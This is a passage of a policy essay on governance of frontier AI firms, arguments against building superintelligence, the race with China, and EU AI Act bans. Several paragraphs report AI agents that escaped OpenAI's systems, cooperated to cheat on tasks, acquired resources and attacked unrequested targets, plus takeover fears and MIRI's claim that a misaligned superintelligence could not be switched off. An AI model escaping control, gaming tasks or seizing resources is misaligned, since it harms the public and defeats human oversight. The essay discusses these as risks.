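Anthropic's seven founders gained a special share of their own when the company went public in November. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than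 three founders remain in the company that holds it.

Public investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to spend less on safety. But while the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would still leave them with about $4 billion.

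Suppose the Trust's directors think the next model is too dangerous to train, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to go ahead. With all four seats filled, they could outvote the other three directors and either order him to stop or replace him. In early October they could not have done so, because one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive normally broke ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

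The shareholders could also get rid of the Trust through what Fried and Reiter call the "kill switch". They report that a large enough majority can dismiss the trustees, though Anthropic had not published the full details when they wrote in May. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust can prevail in a dispute with Amodei only if many of his colleagues side with it, and a lot of those colleagues own shares.

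Anthropic's spending commitments would add to the pressure. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company has committed about $800 billion to computing and has $131 billion on hand. It could probably survive cancelling one model, but a long halt would make those bills very hard to pay.

### What the prospectus leaves unsaid

The cover of Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), states who elects the directors. But Stokel-Walker found it unclear who has the final say on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement that managers leave that decision to the board.

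Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust chose both of them. But no attorney general has required Anthropic to give this committee the power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has.

The Trust may have other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported a few days before the prospectus came out that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. loops had called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the Trust can appoint. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned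 that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees weak even if none of its drafters wanted that.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the Trust is a real check on Anthropic. It also makes the Trust less useful to Anthropic, which wants the public to believe that someone can stop the company.

### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

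DeepMind's founders had already sold the company when they asked for independent governance, so they had little to bargain with except a threat to leave. As a result, no trust or foundation can stop a DeepMind model, and the decision belongs to the managers and directors of an ordinary company.

### Does the structure change what companies do?

If mission boards and trusts work, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave noticeably better than Google. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared the three companies for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts between money and mission in favour of money.

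Plenty of evidence supports her view. OpenAI dropped its profit cap, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic used to promise to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a model as good or better.

But three companies in the same race cannot show much about the effect of structure. Anthropic might have behaved worse without its trust, and nobody can check. Lévesque's main conclusion, that structure alone does not hold a company to its mission, is modest enough to survive this objection. In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary published before the full report, she makes the stronger claim that these structures "cannot withstand financial pressure". But the OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI in 2025, even though the company had first planned to end that control. That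 took two attorneys general, which suggests that a mission board does better when someone outside the company can enforce its powers.

Lévesque's remedies also come from outside the companies. She thinks going public will weaken their incentives to put mission above profit, but will let campaigners use shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure that securities law requires of listed companies.

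Activists can buy Anthropic shares, question the company and attract publicity, but they can't outvote the founders. Securities law may be more useful, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important. If Anthropic told investors it would stop training under certain conditions and then secretly carried on, it could face an expensive lawsuit. But a company can avoid this liability by being frank. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors who have read it will find it hard to claim that the company hid the danger. The law also compensates shareholders who lose money, but most people at risk from a dangerous model own no shares.

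Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, proposes changing the law on public benefit corporations. Delaware requires these companies to report on their public benefit every two years, but they do not have to publish the report. He wants specific targets with deadlines, independent audits, and a chief ethics officer who can halt a product. His suggested targets, such as safer models, less bias and smaller carbon footprints, are sensible, but like the audits in the mulching satire, they would not change a company's aim.

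### Ben & Jerry's

Lévesque worries that the people who guard a mission will do too little, while Fried and Reiter worry that they may do too much because they answer to nobody. Investors can dismiss ordinary directors who lose their money, but not guardians who choose their own successors. Nobody can tie the guardians' pay to success either, because "benefiting humanity" is too vague to measure.

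Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". The two sides settled their disputes in private for two decades. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

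The directors had harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think OpenAI's board caused it too. Altman stayed, while several of the people most concerned with safety left, and some of them founded competitors.

Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, so he knows the subject well but may not be neutral. His two cases can also be read as showing that the directors had too little practical power to carry out their decisions. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed partly because Unilever had kept control of the money and operations, and OpenAI's directors failed because the staff could leave. Making the directors answer to investors would have prevented the fights, but only because the directors would have given way sooner.

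The complaint that these boards and trusts answer to nobody is still a good one, even for someone who doesn't care about investors. In Lazar's terms, a trustee who decides how much risk humanity should run has no more authority from the public than Altman or Amodei.

### Could the guardians decide that the mission is wrong?

Suppose that the guardians had real power and came to believe that nobody should build superintelligence. Their job is to make sure that the company serves its mission, so it is not obvious that they could act on a belief that the mission itself is a mistake. Much depends on the exact words:

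- **OpenAI:** "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity"
- **Anthropic:** "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity"
- **Google DeepMind:** "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity"

OpenAI's wording leaves its directors the most room to overrule the business. Its mission in 2019 was "to build" safe AGI, but the current clause does not commit it to building anything. Under the legal text, OpenAI will pursue the mission partly by "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research", which would arguably include research on safety. The directors could therefore decide that humanity would be better off if OpenAI stopped trying to build AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company's older charter also contains a clause under which OpenAI would stop competing and help another project that shared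 its values and took safety seriously.

In that case, however, someone else would still build AGI. A director who thinks that nobody should ever build it would find it harder to rely on the clause, because AGI cannot benefit all of humanity if it never exists. She could argue that preventing a harmful AGI is the only way left to keep the promise. That reading is strained, but a court might accept it.

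Permanently ending AI development would be harder to reconcile with Anthropic's stated purpose, because developing advanced AI is half of it. The word "responsibly" in that purpose would let directors pause development for a long time, and they could "maintain" the existing models in the meantime.

They could still probably defend that decision in court. The directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of everyone the company materially affects, and if a model might kill everyone, that includes all of humanity. Under Delaware law, their decision on how to balance these interests stands if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something a person of sound judgement could approve. Fried and Reiter cite this rule to show how little protection OpenAI's investors have. Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation, so the same rule would protect its directors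 if they cancelled the company's most profitable product out of fear for the public.

The trustees are in a more awkward position than the directors. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes a passage that gives the Trust a purpose "that is the same as that of Anthropic". The trustees are therefore supposed to promote the responsible development of advanced AI, and one who thought this a bad aim might feel obliged to resign. Replacing the trustees would not remove the aim. KSL reports that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Anthropic presumably had greedy investors in mind, but the same provisions would obstruct a new owner who wanted to close the company on principle.

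The bigger obstacle is who gets these jobs. Trustees and Foundation directors choose their own successors, who have to be willing to help run a company that builds advanced AI. Someone who thinks building it is wrong is unlikely to be invited or to accept. A member could come to that view after joining, as some employees have, but would then have to persuade a majority of colleagues.

A board that did decide to stop the venture would protect the public from it, or turn the company to another purpose. But the company's staff could move to a competitor, so the work might continue there.

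### The training delay

Anthropic put safety ahead of speed when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He said that the company wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. METR had, however, criticised the company's evidence on misalignment six weeks before the announcement.

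Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

This was more than some readers of the prospectus expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thought its main business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if that failed. Delaying the next model carries some risk for a business like that, so the delay is evidence that a listed company will sometimes give something up for its mission.

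The public may not gain much from the training delay. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but even if it were ten times too low, dangerous capabilities would arrive less than five weeks later than they otherwise would.

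The delay also doesn't show whether the Trust can overrule the business, because Amodei, the chief executive, announced it himself and plainly supported it. He delayed the model to build it more safely, so the company's purpose was never in question either. The Trust would face a much harder test if the trustees wanted to cancel a model that the founders and employees wanted to train.

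## Would better oversight answer those who oppose building superintelligence?

Oversight reforms that satisfy some opponents of superintelligence may do nothing for others, because they oppose it for different reasons. Some expect it to kill everyone, some think it is a poor goal for science, and some object to the power it would give whoever controls it. If Anthropic's Trust had every power its designers intended, and its trustees cancelled the company's next model, some opponents would welcome the decision, but others would point out that OpenAI and Google were still training theirs.

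### The danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They made the best-known case that superintelligence would be fatal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (Soares posts online as So8res.) Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, set out the reasoning in steps:

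- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
- Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, because developers can train a model to behave well but cannot simply write in what it should want.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because people could neither outwit it nor switch it off.

In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no team using "anything like modern methods" could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, it hardly matters who runs the company. They consider Anthropic reckless too, and think it looks good only because observers compare it with its rivals.

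A stronger board or a better auditor at one company would not satisfy those who oppose building superintelligence. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* calls for a worldwide halt that the companies could not veto. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty of this kind, under which each country would ban superintelligence within its borders. Each would also ban work that "materially advance[s]" toward it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

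A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The campaigner Andrea Miotti also wants governments to act before there is another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

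*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* breaks the book's claim into four smaller ones that must all be true, so a sceptic needs to reject only one. Cal Newport rejects the first, that current techniques can reach superintelligence. Dario Amodei accepts that AI may soon be extremely powerful but believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

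So Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about a technical question, and the evidence on it raises problems for both. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. That falls far short of showing that nobody will solve it. But we require a drug company to show that its drug is safe, rather than requiring critics to prove that it is deadly, and METR was not satisfied with Anthropic's evidence that its models are aligned.

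Both sides also cite the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems in the summer of 2026. In a post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He concluded that the industry should slow down, while the other three concluded that it should halt.

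Yudkowsky and Soares still leave a role for oversight. A halt would need inspectors, and because the two object to present methods, someone would have to judge whether later methods were good enough.

### The goal

Other critics would object even if superintelligence were unlikely to kill anyone. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of AGI grew out of seven related ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after their initials. These range from transhumanism (using technology to change human nature) to longtermism (giving great moral weight to the far future). They trace some of these ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics.

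Opponents also object on engineering grounds that a system that is supposed to do anything has no defined job, so no set of tests could cover everything it might do. Engineers can test whether a bridge does its job safely because that job is defined.

The engineering objection is the better of the two. People can pursue a good goal for strange reasons, so we can't judge whether to act on an idea by its history. The founders' beliefs would matter more if the founders were going to control the result, and Torres thinks they are aiming at a "posthuman" future that would replace us. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, 2026), Torres offers fairly thin evidence for this. It includes Amodei's remark that AI could "someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", which describes a possibility more than a plan.

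A defender could answer the engineering objection by pointing out that shops sell laptops and kitchen knives, which have no single job either. But we know roughly what people can do with a knife, whereas the escaped agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A regulator could meet the objection by requiring developers to define what each system is for and to prove it safe for that use. Such a rule would go beyond process reform, because a company that could build only systems with defined jobs would have to give up on AGI.

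Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, ask their fellow researchers to drop the goal voluntarily. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word for different goals and think they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to bad experiments.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money or luck decides which goals win. OpenAI, for instance, defined AGI by "economically valuable work".
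- Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- The field gets used to excluding other disciplines and communities.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). This illustrates the first trap, because a senator who wants to ban superintelligence and an official who is proud of a new "Super Intelligence" website are not discussing the same thing.

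Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues want a wider range of people to choose several specific goals instead of one vague one. Funders and conferences could do much of this without new laws. A laboratory could partly satisfy them by naming the diseases it hopes to cure and building tools for those. That would rescue the venture by changing its purpose. Amodei might answer that aiming for generality has worked, since AI is now overtaking people "in domain after domain", but that success wouldn't show that the goal was worth choosing.

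Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts even the value of general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs, which lack it, have lasted about 1,500 times as long as humans, who have already invented several ways to destroy themselves. Klotz argues that a well-aligned AGI would carry the same danger. The comparison is striking but weak, because humans are a single example and few of us would give up medicine and music so that our species could last as long as horseshoe crabs have. He asks only for caution and doesn't want AI research to end.

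### The power

The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that they take writers' and artists' work without permission, use up land, water and electricity, and rely on badly paid workers. One group in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could filter them out.

Ordinary regulation could deal with much of this extraction. Governments could make companies pay for the work they train on, raise labour standards and limit where data centres go. A company could obey all these rules and still build superintelligence, so extraction is mostly a flaw outside the core premise, unless paying fairly for everything would make the business impossible.

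Concentrated power is harder to regulate away. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies by presenting them as the only people responsible enough to handle the technology. He thinks the warnings also distract governments from people whom AI harms now, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He is probably right that the warnings are convenient for the companies, but that doesn't make the warnings false. He also notes that experts have predicted human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century, but recent progress has made that record much less reassuring.

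Torres objects that nobody asked the public whether to build superintelligence. Torres compares the situation to a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. The police would presumably step in before the company published a transparency report. Torres overstates Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI, giving it as a 25% chance that AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares report it as a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. The analogy works almost as well with the lower figure. A binding public decision could answer some of Torres's objection, whereas the companies' own consultations asked people only how a chatbot should behave.

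Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Amodei's plan to slow AI down. He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself when Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Legislation would answer his objection better than any promise from the company.

Even if a superintelligence obeyed perfectly, someone would still have to decide who gives it orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the AI labs have no good plan for this. He uses "handoverism" to mean letting AI systems take charge and hoping they rule well. He says most of the labs know people don't want this but have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative worse, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, nobody has yet designed a form of governance that would answer this objection.

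### What the laboratories say

Amodei's defence starts with the people AI could save. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. A ten-year ban on advanced AI could be fatal for someone who is dying now.

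In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks critics are wrong to treat the risk as fixed. He says that stopping would deprive people of AI's benefits or put the technology in the hands of authoritarian states.

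He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside each company, limits on using AI to improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. This would satisfy someone who thinks the main problem is haste, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a slower company to reach the same catastrophe later.

That leaves the claim that careful people should build superintelligence because somebody else will do it anyway. The argument needs four premises:

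1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever this company does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome better.
3. Its participation does not speed up the race enough to cancel that gain.
4. If taking part makes the expected outcome better, it is permissible.

### Will someone build it anyway?

The first premise is convincing if only one company leaves. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that if OpenAI closed, some other company or country "would destroy the world in its stead". Chinese companies also want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach it with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

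Governments may be able to stop the race to superintelligence even if no company can do so alone. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian politicians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the race needs huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of energy. Governments could control access to both. He thinks company leaders would like someone to end the race but wrongly believe that this is impossible.

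*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests, depending on how evenly matched the rivals are, how much the winner gains and how much uncertainty there is. If two equal rivals race and there is a 20% chance that AI destroys both, each has a 40% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing to the other. A government would have to value victory very highly to prefer those odds to a truce.

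Each side would have to be able to check that the truce was being kept. Employees of the leading laboratories pointed out in an open letter that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, and asked the US government to help develop them (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

AI diplomacy between the United States and China has barely begun. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported that the US Treasury Secretary said on 11 November that the dialogue had started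 (2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). Neither agreement limits what anyone may build.

Amodei wants cooperation with China but also wants the United States to keep powerful chips from it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers complained he was asking for cooperation and containment at once. The two are compatible in principle, since the United States restricted exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. But a country has less reason to slow down if it thinks the other side wants a permanent lead.

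It is also unclear how much a Chinese lead would matter. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why people assume Americans would still control a system that powerful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American system that escaped human control would be no better for Americans than a Chinese system that did the same.

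The first premise gives a company some reason not to quit quietly, but it gives a government no reason to reject a treaty. A company that relies on the premise should want governments to make it false. Amodei supports coordinated slowing but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The word "undesirable" suggests that he would not support a pause even if rivals could be made to join.

### Does a careful developer help?

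Amodei calls his answer the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's example leads other companies to accept more oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined it in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But the accord also followed a summer of alarming failures, so Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. According to Basu, the accord is a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding", and it leaves the companies to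 police themselves.

If MIRI is right about current methods, none of this helps much, because a careful company would end in the same disaster as a careless one. The second premise therefore depends on the technical dispute, and a regulator can't assume either answer.

### Does taking part speed up the race?

Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, which implies that bringing powerful AI forward by a year or two could greatly increase it. Nobody has good numbers for these effects, but suppose, purely for illustration, that a careful developer lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points through better practices and raises it by three by leaving less time. The world would then be safer without that developer.

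*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how competition between laboratories affects speed and risk. Three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Adding laboratories also raises the total risk in the cases the model considers. These results depend on assumptions, including that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The model also compares a race only with a shared rule, so it does not show what the other companies would do if one left, which a company deciding whether to leave needs to know.

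Anthropic kept doing research during its training delay, so the forecast that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days doesn't cover what would happen if the company left. The forecast therefore can't show that Anthropic's participation does little harm, even though the small effect of pausing seems to suggest it.

The history is less favourable to the laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard of people who started their own frontier companies because they were frightened of what Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might do. If several groups each think they are the careful ones, the argument for joining the race leads more of them to join.

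Leaving could also raise awareness, as well as remove one competitor. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the blogger Scott Alexander's criticism of a strategy called SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks campaigners put too much effort into getting individual people to stop. Mowshowitz replies that public resignations obviously work. Jacob Coxon's got attention, and a company that closed because its product was too dangerous would get far more. It is unclear whether governments would then act.

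### Would a better outcome make it right?

A passenger who grabs the wheel of a driverless bus rolling downhill might hit someone, but if she lowers everyone's chance of dying, nobody has much of a complaint against her. Amodei could say that Anthropic is in the same position. This is a good reply to those who think it is always wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and it makes the fourth premise plausible if the first three are true.

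The reply works only if Anthropic reduces the danger. A company that increased the danger in exchange for faster cures would be gambling with other people's lives for benefits that some of them might decline. Amodei's defence contains both arguments, and people should assess them separately. Unlike the passenger, who gains nothing from keeping the bus moving, Anthropic's founders own billions of dollars of shares. That is a good reason for somebody else to check their judgement, though it doesn't make it wrong.

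Governments can find the same premises tempting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants several assumptions of those who want their country to race, but still argues that racing is not in the country's interest. It adds that these arguments also undermine the moral case for racing.

### A public project

If the objection is that private companies are deciding for everyone, a government could take over development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might run a single national project, without taking a position on whether it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. A separate team would develop ways to verify compliance with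 an international agreement.

The project's leaders would also keep the option of "abandoning the goal of quickly building AGI" if they found compelling evidence that they could not do it safely. No frontier company has as clear a provision for abandoning its goal. But the leaders could give up building AGI quickly and still build it slowly, and Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the project would probably exist to beat America's adversaries.

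Such a board could have a great advantage over the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman, because the staff could not simply continue their work at Microsoft, though they might still go abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use emergency powers to take control of so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute how far those powers go.

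But an option to stop is worth little if nobody is willing to use it. American scientists began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet the project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

A national project would satisfy those who mainly object to companies making the decision, especially if Congress had voted for it after a real debate, though people in other countries would still have no vote. It would do little to answer Hao and O'Sullivan's objections, because it would move a dangerous amount of power from several companies to one government. Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues would still consider AGI a poor goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares would see the project as one more team using present methods.

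An international project could do better. If the United States and China both joined and stopped all rival work, nobody could justify rushing by pointing to the other country. The governments involved would also represent more of the people at risk. But the members would still have to agree on who controlled the result, and a single body with the world's only superintelligence might frighten O'Sullivan more than three competing companies do.

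Yudkowsky and Soares might accept an international body that stopped everyone, including itself, from building superintelligence, at least until methods improved. This arrangement would be very close to the treaty they want, with a research institute added.

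## When do governments ban an AI venture for its purpose instead of regulating how it works?

A treaty against superintelligence would outlaw a purpose, and governments have already banned several less ambitious kinds of AI on that basis. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows how they choose between a ban and regulation. It bans some practices outright and allows others if the people responsible follow rules about how the systems work.

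### Two lists

Article 5 of the Act contains the bans. Most have applied since February 2025, and they include:

- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them or an assessment of their personality
- building a face recognition database by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- reading the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons
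- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

A company cannot make these practices legal by carrying them out more carefully. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but public examples are hard to find.

A second list covers "high-risk" uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Companies may sell systems for these uses if they test each system for risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works, keep logs and make sure a person can overrule it.

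In principle, a practice belongs on the EU's list of banned AI practices if no safeguard could reconcile it with basic values such as dignity and equality. For the high-risk list, the main considerations are how severe and likely the harm is, whether it can be undone, and how much people depend on the outcome. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list itself, but a new ban requires the European Parliament and the member states' governments to change the law.

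Campaigning also moves some uses of AI from regulated to banned. Sharma recounts that the first draft of the EU AI Act mainly required companies to tell people when they were using emotion recognition on them. Campaigners objected that this risked "legitimising a practice" with almost no scientific basis, and the final law banned emotion recognition at work and in schools.

Clearview AI's method falls under the EU AI Act's ban on indiscriminately copying face images. The Act does not ban all face recognition, so a police force can still search its own mugshots. In effect, the legislators agreed with Clearview's critics that collecting people's face images without asking is wrong and that no safeguard would fix that.

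Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been on the high-risk list, which covers systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The city would have had to examine its training data, document the model and keep staff in charge of decisions, most of which it did anyway. It would also have had to assess the effect on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. But it would not have needed to persuade the regulator that the system should exist, so the Participation Council's objection would have had no more force than it did in 2022.

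### The exceptions

Critics complain most about what the Act lets police and governments do. Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or independent authority first. The Act classifies searching recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning it, so police can often run the same search later under looser rules. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

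According to Sharma, political compromise narrowed the bans campaigners had won. The final law did not ban software that predicts where crime will happen, for example, and it gave law enforcement fairly open exemptions.

The exceptions for live face recognition are easier to defend than the gaps in the emotion recognition ban. Face recognition often works, and finding a kidnapped child is very important, although the police would still have to install the cameras and software beforehand, which is much of what da Hora objects to. But if software cannot read emotions, as Sharma thinks, it makes little sense to ban its use on call centre workers and let police use it on suspects, who have more to lose.

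### The ban on undressing apps

The EU's newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material.

An app whose purpose is to make such pictures is illegal. A general image generator is illegal only if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using it and its maker lacks adequate safeguards. The first rule bans a purpose, while the second is closer to a process reform because the company can add filters and keep the same business. An app that really checked for consent could also stay on sale.

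It is not yet clear which safeguards are adequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban is too new to have an enforcement record.

The fines may not deter the developers of these apps. For a small company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a developer with €200,000 in annual turnover risks at most €14,000, less than a month's revenue. An order to take the app off the market would hurt them much more than a fine.

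The amending law that introduced this ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. For at least another year, Europe will have the bans without most of the high-risk rules. A city that launched a successor to Smart Check tomorrow would have to obey data protection law, but not yet the high-risk duties.

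### Arguments for and against banning a purpose

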